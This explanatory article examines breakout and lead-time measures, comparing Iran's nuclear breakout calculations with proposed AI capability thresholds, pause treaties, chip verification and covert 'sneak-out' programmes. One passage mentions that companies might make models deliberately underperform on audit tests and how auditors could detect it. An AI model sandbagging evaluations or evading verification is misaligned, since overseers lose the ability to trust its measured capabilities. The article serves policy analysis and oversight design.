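# Lead-time measures for AI capability thresholds: what they assume about intent and speed

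## What is a lead-time measure, and why is it proposed for AI?

A lead-time measure is an estimate of how long an actor, such as a country or a company, would need to get from a stated level of capability to a stated dangerous one if it tried. The best-known example is breakout time in nuclear diplomacy, which is roughly the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. Some researchers now want to use a similar number to decide where AI development should stop or slow down.

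Suppose governments agree that a certain kind of AI system, which nobody has built yet, would be too dangerous to build. They have to set a limit somewhere short of that system, and it is hard to decide how far short because they have to allow for the possibility that somebody crosses the limit anyway.

Many proposals draw the line differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives examples of limits based on whether a system can, without human help, copy itself, perform a large fraction of today's cognitive labour, or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt, would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. An opinion piece in Mint,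 *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, calls for an end to the production of chips that can train new frontier models. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI developers set their own thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Whichever line governments choose, they still have to work out how much time would remain once an actor crossed it.

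That time can be short even when the limit looks cautious. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, considers a scenario in which an unrestrained developer takes 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so the developer needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and only about three for the second. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. But if progress followed a similar pattern, a developer that continued past a limit set at the halfway mark would reach the top of the scale in about three months.

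### A worked example

In a hypothetical agreement, two countries score AI systems from 0 to 100 and treat 100 as the point of danger, such as a system that can run AI research with no human help. They agree that nobody may train a system that scores above 60. Sixty is the permitted level, the highest capability the agreement allows. It is also a capability threshold, a level at which a rule, treaty or company policy requires some action, which in this case is to stop.

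One of the countries has a system at 60 and decides to break the agreement. It uses every chip it owns, makes no attempt to hide, and would reach 100 in twelve months. Those twelve months are its lead time from 60 to 100, and also its breakout time, because the figure assumes that the country has already decided to break the agreement and that nobody interferes.

The other country needs three months to carry out a response, whether sanctions, sabotage or restarting its own programme. It therefore has to discover the violation within nine months, which is the response window. An open dash that uses every data centre in a country is hard to miss, so nine months may be plenty.

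The violator could instead move a tenth of its chips to an undeclared site and work in secret, which is called sneak-out. With so little hardware, it would need thirty months. If inspectors take twenty-eight months to find the site, this slow route succeeds where the fast one would have failed, even though its longer response window of twenty-seven months makes it look less threatening.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspectors caught violations of nuclear agreements. An older inspection system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. None of the programmes it missed produced a weapon before being discovered or abandoned, but Iraq came close, and governments greatly strengthened inspections afterwards. A breakout time calculated for the declared facilities would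 have given little warning of these programmes.

### Three quantities with one name

People who write about AI policy use "lead time", "lead" and "extra time" for at least three different things, which are easy to confuse because all of them are measured in months.

The worked example concerns a violator's time to danger. Designers of treaties and inspection systems need this number when deciding where to set the permitted level, how many chips anyone may hold and how quickly inspectors must notice that something is wrong. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state that if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, each must detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any single country could break out.

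A government that worries about falling behind is concerned with a different measure, which is how far the leader is ahead of a rival. This lead affects whether the leader can slow down at all without being overtaken. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain more time to manage risks and partly for leverage in negotiations. Barnett and Scher list measuring the US lead as an open research question. It is harder than it sounds because "six months ahead" can mean two things. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, the raw lead is six months but the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress from diffusion, meaning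 the spread of the leader's own advances. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of new advances to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

Lead time can also mean how much warning a developer will get before its own model reaches a threshold. This is a forecast of ordinary progress that doesn't depend on anyone cheating, and a company can use it to work out when its safeguards and tests have to be ready. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was talking about this kind of lead time in September 2026 when he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make models safer (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

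A company can have a long lead time by one of these measures and a short one by another. For example, it might be a year ahead of every competitor but two months from its own threshold. Improving one measure can also worsen another. A developer that slows down gets more warning before its own threshold but loses some of its lead over rivals unless they slow down too. Amodei wants the frontier to move more slowly, but he also backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake. Chip restrictions also increase the time a potential violator would need to reach any given capability level.

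So a number that suits one of these decisions can mislead in another. An American official who hears that China is "six months behind" learns something about the race, but very little about how long China, or anyone else, would need to get from today's systems to a catastrophic one. A pause agreement depends on that length of time, which is also the one comparable to nuclear breakout time.

### Capability and intent

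Breakout time measures an actor's capability, meaning what it could do with its chips, models, researchers and electricity. It doesn't measure intent, which an analyst would judge from official statements, budgets, intercepted orders, or the gains the actor could expect from cheating. Two countries with identical data centres and models have the same breakout time, even if one is planning to cheat and the other would never consider it.

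The "worst case" in the definition is fairly narrow. It assumes that the actor has already decided to proceed, so no time is spent deliberating, and that it commits all its usable chips and its best people to the project. It also assumes that no sabotage, sanctions, change of government, power cut or other event interrupts the work. A breakout time of twelve months therefore means that the actor could reach the threshold in twelve months if all these assumptions held. It is not a prediction, because it doesn't account for how likely the actor is to try.

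Lead-time measures track capability rather than intent because intent is hard to observe from outside and a new leader can reverse it in a day, while a large data centre takes much longer to build. A limit based on capability therefore continues to protect people if intentions change for the worse. The parties to a treaty are also unlikely to agree on which of them is trustworthy, and a capability limit doesn't require them to. However, the measure doesn't distinguish harmless actors from hostile ones, so a rule based on it may impose heavy restrictions to prevent something that nobody was going to do.

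Gan's model separates catch-up time from the temptation to break out. It calculates catch-up time from its physical side, which covers computing power, research and diffusion, and the temptation from payoffs that represent what each country would gain by cheating, cooperating or racing. Gan does not estimate from data how much countries value survival and strategic control, because there is no evidence to guide those values. The physical side also rests on many assumptions, but inspectors could at least check the number of chips.

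A worst-case estimate assumes that the actor makes a full effort and meets no obstacles, but it doesn't allow for the estimator's ignorance of how fast AI research would go. An estimator can still underestimate that speed by a factor of two, in which case the real worst case is worse than the published one.

### How the idea reached the AI debate

Much of the initial appeal of lead-time measures for AI came from comparing AI chips to nuclear material. Enriched uranium is scarce, countable and hard to make, and an inspector who knows how much of it a country has can judge roughly how close that country is to a bomb. Barnett and Scher give similar reasons for monitoring chips: advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. According to the Mint piece, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years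 to train models on a scale well beyond the present frontier, and would have to deceive the world about their use throughout.

The nuclear comparison has weaknesses that affect any lead-time measure borrowed from it. A half-finished AI programme can produce tools that speed up the rest of the work, whereas half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the other half. It is also harder to tell when an AI programme has reached the threshold. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how British and American aircraft confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington doubted the result. The essay argues that superintelligent AI is unlikely to have an equivalent of those filters, and that either side's intelligence services would be unlikely to know when the threshold had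 been reached. A lead time needs a stated end point, so if observers cannot recognise the dangerous level when an actor reaches it, they will find it hard to estimate how far away it is.

Speed was already a concern in this literature by 2023, when Baker argued that states must be able to catch defectors quickly and reliably, or harmful defection becomes much more likely. One of Baker's sample rules was effectively a capability threshold. It said that training of a large model should stop if the model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark.

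Barnett and Scher, who work in MIRI's technical governance team, used the term "breakout time" in May 2025, in a catalogue of about 400 research questions. They asked how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip of the class of Nvidia's H100 from various starting points, how long a state would need to build a covert AI data centre, and how long an actor would take to reach a particular level of model capability. They did not estimate these times. They also defined the term inconsistently. In the passage on chips, breakout time is the time an actor needs to carry out some prohibited activity. In the passage on sabotage, it is the time needed to advance *secretly* beyond the permitted level, which is closer to sneak-out. This second definition doesn't specify a dangerous level that the actor must reach, so an actor might pass the permitted level in weeks and still be years from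 anything catastrophic.

They also noted that a government could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, or by deleting the most capable models and going back to weaker ones. Deleting models might be necessary, they noted, if AI systems became able to automate AI research, because breakout times could then be very short even for an actor with limited computing power.

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal for an enforceable pause based the rule itself on breakout time. Negotiators would first choose a breakout time (the proposal suggests at least two to three years) and then set the permitted level low enough to provide it. Breakout time would end at full self-improvement without human involvement, or at the ability to help people carry out biological attacks. If somebody leaked a method that made training much cheaper,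 the overseers could lower the permitted level, order the destruction of models above it, or reduce the number of chips that any one party may hold.

The pressure to settle on some limit has since grown. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the means to slow it more sharply.

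Gan's November 2026 paper is about how long a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance once a pause has begun. It uses yet another end point, the moment the violator overtakes the frozen frontier. Gan treats this as the loss of the leader's strategic position, though the violator may still be well short of a catastrophic capability. Gan acknowledges how much depends on this choice of end point. In the same scenario, a leader that observed a 36-month pause while the follower advanced would fall behind but, after restarting, still reach the top of the scale first.

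The result most relevant to a capability limit is that the same limit gives less lead time the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's scenario, both countries leave their models where they are, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts to cheat on the first day needs twelve months to catch up. If it waits a year before it starts, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

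## How is nuclear breakout time calculated, and what does it leave out?

The 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of about a year. To calculate breakout time, an analyst works out how much more enrichment a country needs to turn its present uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, then divides by how much enrichment its centrifuges can do in a year. Inspectors can count most of the inputs, which is a large part of the measure's appeal. But the calculation leaves out the work of building the bomb, and it covers only the facilities the analyst knows about.

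### The target and the work

The usual target in a breakout calculation is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) "significant quantity", which is 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes this as a conservative estimate for a first-generation weapon. Estimates for Iran usually concern uranium. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the breakout calculation omitted plutonium because Iran's reactor was still under construction.

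Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to separate the molecules containing U-235 from the slightly heavier ones. One machine does very little enrichment, so plants connect many of them in cascades. A cascade produces a stream of enriched uranium and a much larger stream of waste that still contains a little U-235.

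Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of U-235 in each. V measures how thoroughly sorted a batch is. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the batch gets purer in either direction, so the formula gives the increase in sorting from what enters the plant to what leaves it. All the U-235 that goes in must come out, so F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w).

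Suppose a plant makes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 from natural uranium at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the waste. It needs 5,456 kg of feed and discards 5,431 kg. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The formula gives 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,820 SWU.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's March 2015 fact sheet *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) use about 4,000 in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, mainly because they assume a bomb needs 20 kg of uranium in gas form, while Heinonen assumes 27 kg.

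The operator can also change how much work is needed, within limits. Leaving 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3% cuts the work to about 4,260 SWU but raises the feed from 5.5 to 7.2 tonnes. A country with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges can therefore go faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste.

### A worked example with the limits of the 2015 deal

The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, and to keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%. According to the Washington Institute fact sheet, Iran's IR-1s had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each. At 1 SWU each, the permitted machines would need 11.4 months to produce 25 kg from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives one year for 5,060 machines, 10 months for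 6,104 and 6.8 months for 9,000, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the number of machines.

The stockpile shortens the breakout time. Uranium makes up only about two thirds of the gas's weight, so 300 kg of gas contains roughly 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that to 90% yields about 7.6 kg and takes about 530 SWU. The other 17.4 kg has to come from natural uranium, which takes about 3,350 SWU. The total is now 3,880 SWU, so the breakout time is 9.2 months.

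That is well short of a year, but the answer depends heavily on each machine's output. If an IR-1 produces only 0.8 SWU a year, the average that Lincy and Milhollin take from Iran's production data, the same work takes 11.5 months. Other factors also lengthen the time, such as the weeks technicians would spend rearranging cascades, machine breakdowns and uranium lost in processing.

Extra centrifuges would shorten the breakout time. The deal left the dismantled centrifuges intact and in storage, and according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iran could plausibly reinstall all of them within 45 days. So "about 12 months" was a reasonable estimate for the permitted equipment, but it depended on judgements that another competent analyst could make differently.

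### Why a 20% stockpile shortens the time so much

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, because enrichment removes the unwanted isotope and most of that removal happens early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. If none of those are lost, reaching 3.67% means removing about 810 of the other atoms. At 20%, about 35 atoms remain in total, and going from there to 90% removes only about 27 more, leaving about 8.

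The formula gives the following figures for producing 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, again with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, using 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges that each do 1 SWU a year. The figures exclude the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 5,456 kg | 4,820 SWU | 11.4 months |
| 3.67% | 665 kg | 1,725 SWU | 4.1 months |
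| 20% | 114 kg | 462 SWU | 33 days |
| 60% | 38 kg | 113 SWU | 8 days |

The table also shows why the deal needed several limits at once. If it had capped centrifuges but let Iran stockpile unlimited 3.67% enriched uranium, the breakout time would eventually have fallen to about four months. That would have required 665 kg, more than three times the 203 kg the deal permitted.

### How the estimates for Iran moved

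The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) traces the estimates to mid-2020. Before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted that stock. The 2015 deal then brought the estimate to about 12 months. The US director of national intelligence gave a similar figure in January 2019, when Iran was still complying with the deal.

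The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, slightly more than 6,100 working IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. Estimates of breakout time then ranged from three to six months, partly because the advanced centrifuges had little public operating history and analysts had to guess how well they worked. In January 2020 David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, had estimated two to three months for a stockpile of similar size, according to Scientific American's *How Quickly Can Iran Make a Nuclear Bomb?*.

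Iran started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, and breakout estimates fell to days. In September 2023, Albright's institute calculated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in 12 days, using 40 kg of its 60% uranium and three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. Bernard reported the estimate in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, a headline that presents the time needed to make the material as the time needed to make a weapon.

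Lincy and Milhollin estimated that, as of May 2025, Iran's two main enrichment sites could do about 130 SWU a day, and that turning 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade gas for one bomb took 96 SWU. At that rate, the enrichment for one bomb would in theory take less than a day. Their published estimate was about a week for five bombs, which they described as a theoretical minimum that Iran would probably exceed. When enrichment takes only hours or days, an estimate that leaves out the time needed to move material and rearrange cascades is not very informative.

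### What is known since the strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. A second war began in February 2026. The most prominent estimates since then measure the time to a finished weapon, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. According to ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, US intelligence agencies believed before the first strikes that Iran could make the material and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, and two months of fighting in 2026 did not change it. Israel National News' *US report* called this same estimate "breakout time". A reader who compared it with the 2023 breakout estimate of 12 days would conclude that the strikes had delayed Iran by far more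 than the intelligence agencies believed.

An ordinary breakout calculation is now very hard because inspectors can't supply the inputs. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). US and Israeli officials say that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to a deep underground site called Pickaxe Mountain, according to Sharifi's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear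 Bomb*. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that none of this is verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to advance towards a bomb.

A single surviving cascade could greatly shorten breakout time. Lincy and Milhollin assume that Iran's IR-6 centrifuge produces 6.6 SWU a year and takes up about a square metre. At that rate, one cascade of 174 machines could produce the 96 SWU needed for one bomb's material in about a month, on less floor space than a tennis court. If Iran has no working cascade, or can't reach the buried uranium, the enrichment would take much longer.

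### From the material to a weapon

Once Iran had enough weapons-grade gas, it would still have to convert it to metal, shape the metal into a core, combine the core with explosives and detonators, and fit the result to a missile or another delivery system. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimated that these steps would take a further 6 to 18 months.

According to leaked reports cited by the Arms Control Association, an assessment prepared for Israel's defence minister in June 2020 concluded that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in six months but would need about two years to build one.

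Amos Yadlin and Ephraim Asculai examine the two-year estimate for an Iranian bomb in *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?* (Institute for National Security Studies, January 2021). The estimate assumes that Iran spends six months on enrichment and only then begins 18 months of work on the weapon. In their pessimistic scenario, Iran has already made most of the components in secret and does the remaining work during enrichment, so it has a bomb within four to six months. The scenario they considered probable took eight months to a year. Most of the difference depends on how far the weapon work has progressed and whether it can run alongside enrichment, neither of which can be determined from centrifuge counts.

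Breakout time also assumes that one bomb is the goal. A country that wanted to test its design would need enough material for at least two bombs. Without a test, it would have to rely on a single device that might not work. The Arms Control Association considers it highly improbable that Iran would accept the consequences of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested weapon.

This objection was stronger when material was scarce. In 2015, under the deal's limits, producing enough material for a second bomb would have roughly doubled the time, because all the extra material would have had to come from natural uranium. By May 2025, it would have added about a day.

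The 90% end point is open to dispute. The IAEA's 25 kg strictly refers to the U-235 in the uranium, so 41.7 kg at 60% is also a significant quantity. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran could have 4 ‘crude’ nukes in 3 months*, Albright argues that Iran could readily adapt its designs to use 60% uranium and make a fairly compact explosive without further enrichment. If he is right, Iran had roughly ten bombs' worth of usable material before the strikes, and its breakout time by the usual definition was already zero. Lincy and Milhollin accept that a bomb using 60% uranium is possible, but they expect it to be heavier and harder to deliver, and think Iran would be unlikely to choose it when reaching 90% takes so little time.

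### Three to five weeks, or six months?

In January 2025, experts disagreed publicly about how long it would take to build the weapon itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How quickly could Iran build its first nuclear weapon?* argued that Iran could build a bomb in as little as three to five weeks once it had enough weapons-grade uranium. The estimate came from Hui Zhang's study of China's first bomb, which Chinese engineers assembled within weeks of obtaining the uranium.

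Albright and Burkhard (2025) replied two days later for the Institute for Science and International Security in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran’s short timeline*. They estimated that Iran would need about six months to build a crude weapon. They argued that China had extensive Russian help and could work uninterrupted on every part of its programme, and that Iran had neither advantage. They mainly objected that three to five weeks is only possible if every component except the uranium core is already finished, and they saw no evidence that Iran had reached that point.

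The two estimates start from different points, so they seem to disagree more than they do. Zhang counts from the day the uranium is ready, while Albright and Burkhard count from the decision to build a weapon. They also describe a worst case in which Iran works secretly on the other components for four months before making any weapons-grade uranium. Once it had enough, it would still need six to ten weeks, at least twice the Bulletin's figure. Four months plus six to ten weeks is roughly six months, so the four months of preparation account for much of the gap.

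Outsiders had the least insight into whether Iran had already done such work. Albright and Burkhard's objection to the Chinese comparison seems right on the public evidence, since nobody had shown that the components existed. But that evidence was not very reassuring either. Lincy and Milhollin note that in mid-2024 US intelligence agencies dropped their longstanding statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. The Institute's own *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* gives six months for a crude bomb and two years for a missile warhead with the infrastructure to produce more, so even a single organisation's estimate depends on the kind of bomb it has in mind.

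### Secret routes

Breakout time leaves out both the work of building a weapon, which makes the danger look closer than it is, and undeclared facilities, which makes it look further away. It is therefore not a consistently cautious measure.

Lincy and Milhollin say that no country has ever diverted inspected material and dashed openly for a bomb, because it would risk being caught and attacked before it succeeded. Crisis Group lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania among the countries that tried secret facilities instead, with varying success, and notes that Iran built both of its enrichment plants secretly. The one at Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that a hidden plant of that size could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in about four months with Iran's IR-2m centrifuges, or two and a half months with IR-6s. The machines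 would cover about twice the area of an ice-hockey rink.

These times are shorter than the 12 months calculated for the declared plants under the deal, because the hidden plant uses better centrifuges. Secrecy doesn't have to slow a programme down if the permitted equipment is old and the hidden equipment is new. Better centrifuges also let a country do the same work in a smaller building, which is harder to find.

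A country can also combine the two routes. Heinonen's fact sheet describes how Iran could enrich uranium to a low level in a known plant and then finish enriching it at a small secret one. It also describes "creep-out", in which a country gradually exceeds its limits without an obvious dash. Under the interim agreement, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5% below 7.5 tonnes, yet none of the IAEA reports up to March 2015 showed that it had. Each small excess shortens the breakout time a little, and it may be hard to say which one should provoke a response. Yadlin and Asculai say that the breakout calculation could be meaningless if the covert part of a programme is significant.

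### Five attributes, of which analysts usually measure one

Levite and Dalton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, set out what a country needs before it is close to having usable nuclear weapons. They define a nuclear threshold state as one that could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Such a state has to develop five attributes, though not all at the same pace:

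- fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium
- weaponisation and system integration, which covers the people, knowledge and facilities needed to build a working warhead around that material
- delivery vehicles that can carry the warhead and set it off at the target
- militarisation, which includes command and control, training, security and plans for use
- policy and strategy, including a plan for moving quickly to production and for using the threshold position politically in the meantime.

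In principle, an analyst could estimate how long a country needs for each step toward a nuclear weapon. Levite and Dalton explain that in practice breakout time covers only fissile material, because it is a critical bottleneck and is easier to observe and quantify than the rest. Institutional mandates reinforce this focus, since the IAEA's covers fissile material and related activities, and no international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead design or delivery systems.

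There are good reasons to focus on fissile material. Yadlin and Asculai observe that in most if not all countries that built the bomb, producing the material took longer than developing the explosive mechanism. Enrichment also needs large plants, whereas a country can make the other components on a laboratory scale while enrichment is under way. An outsider who can't tell whether those components are ready may sensibly assume that they are, and treat the material as the last obstacle. The calculation also let negotiators express limits on centrifuges, stockpiles and enrichment levels in the same unit, months.

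The drawback is that countries don't always develop the attributes in that order. In 1977 Soviet and American intelligence discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. An analyst who measured only its stock of material would have missed the clearest sign of what it was doing. Both governments then pressed South Africa to stop. It did not carry out a test there, but it later built a handful of weapons in secret.

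## How would a lead time to an AI threshold be calculated?

To calculate a lead time for AI, an analyst has to choose a dangerous endpoint, a starting level, an actor, the computing power and staff that actor has, and the route it takes (its own research, copying, or stealing a finished model). Each choice can change the answer by months or years. The analyst also needs a model of how fast research turns chips into capability, because AI has no equivalent of the uranium enrichment formula, which gives the work needed to get from one enrichment level to another. In Gan's model, which is one attempt at this, a follower "six months behind" might need anything from about four months to more than a year to catch up.

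### The dangerous endpoint

AI has no agreed threshold comparable to the IAEA's 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Suggested thresholds include the ability to self-copy and the ability to help with biological attacks, and a developer might reach one years before another.

Even papers that share a milestone can define it differently. Gan takes two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that fully automates coding, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Gan's paper, the Automated Coder automates machine-learning engineering, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Machine-learning engineering involves more than writing code, and cognitive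 work includes much more than science, so two inspectors using the same milestone names could start and end their measurements at different times.

A benchmark score would be easier to write into a rule. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the ECI, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. But a score on a general index doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a virus. Negotiators would still have to decide which score counts as dangerous, and revisit that decision if a new model was unusually good at one harmful task and mediocre at everything else.

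An amount of training compute is more like a weight of uranium in that inspectors could count it in advance. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* warns that a system that needs a city-sized data centre to train today may later need only hardware that a university owns.

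### The starting level

The starting level is the capability of the best model the actor can use on the first day. For a leading developer, that is its best internal model, which may be stronger than anything it sells. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors see evaluations of internal models. It expects some companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests, but thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its score rises sharply.

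For everyone else, the starting level is at least that of the best open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and run or modify the model. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on the ECI since January. One of its earlier calculations gave three months. The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so an eight-point gap doesn't convert into a fixed number of months.

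The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at cyber attacks in particular. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the lag was four to seven months. AISI ran two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.
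- On a simulated attack against a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

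The choice of test may matter more than the date. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the lag, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside providers, where the models may perform worse.

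GLM and the other leading open-weight models in AISI's tests come from Chinese companies, so these lags also give a rough idea of how far China's published models trail American ones. They don't cover models that Chinese companies have built but not released. AISI also cautions against inferring a lag in other capabilities from its cyber results.

Open-weight models also limit how far a treaty can push back the starting level. A government can order a company to delete a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight one, because people may have copied it to private machines that nobody monitors. AISI also notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If governments deleted every model above a certain level, a violator could still start from the best open-weight model that anyone had kept. With the closed frontier six months ahead of the open one, a rollback could erase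 at most about six months of progress. Each stronger open-weight release raises the level a violator could start from, so an agreement meant to keep rollback available has to restrict new releases as well.

### The actor, its chips and its staff

An estimate of eighteen months to a dangerous system could be reasonable for a leading company but very poor for a hidden government laboratory. In one example from the AI Futures Project, a leading company working at full speed gets from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a year and a half. In the project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China move their chips into data centres that both countries audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme running on the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain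 a decisive advantage.

Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. The decade is a rough figure. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess, and says that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

An analyst who knows how many chips an actor has must still convert that number into a research speed. Gan uses a research elasticity of one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's chips would then work at a tenth of the leader's speed. If the elasticity were one, that actor would work at a hundredth of the leader's speed, and a cap on chips would give much more protection.

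The lead time also depends on how the actor uses its chips. The 18 months in Gan's scenario assume a developer that spends half its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. In a true breakout, if the developer turned away its customers and put all its compute into capability research, Gan's equation gives about 14 months.

Staff are harder to include because Gan's equation has no separate term for researchers. Their number and skill have to be reflected in the assumed pace of research. A calculation based on chips would greatly overestimate the speed of a country that owned plenty of chips but had few people who could run a large training project. It could also underestimate the speed of a secret programme if experienced researchers left a leading company to join it.

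### Research, copying or theft

An actor that relies on its own research has to repeat work the leader has already done. It can avoid some of that work by reading published papers or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project argues that one reason for the United States to slow its own companies, even if China doesn't agree to slow down, is that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal.

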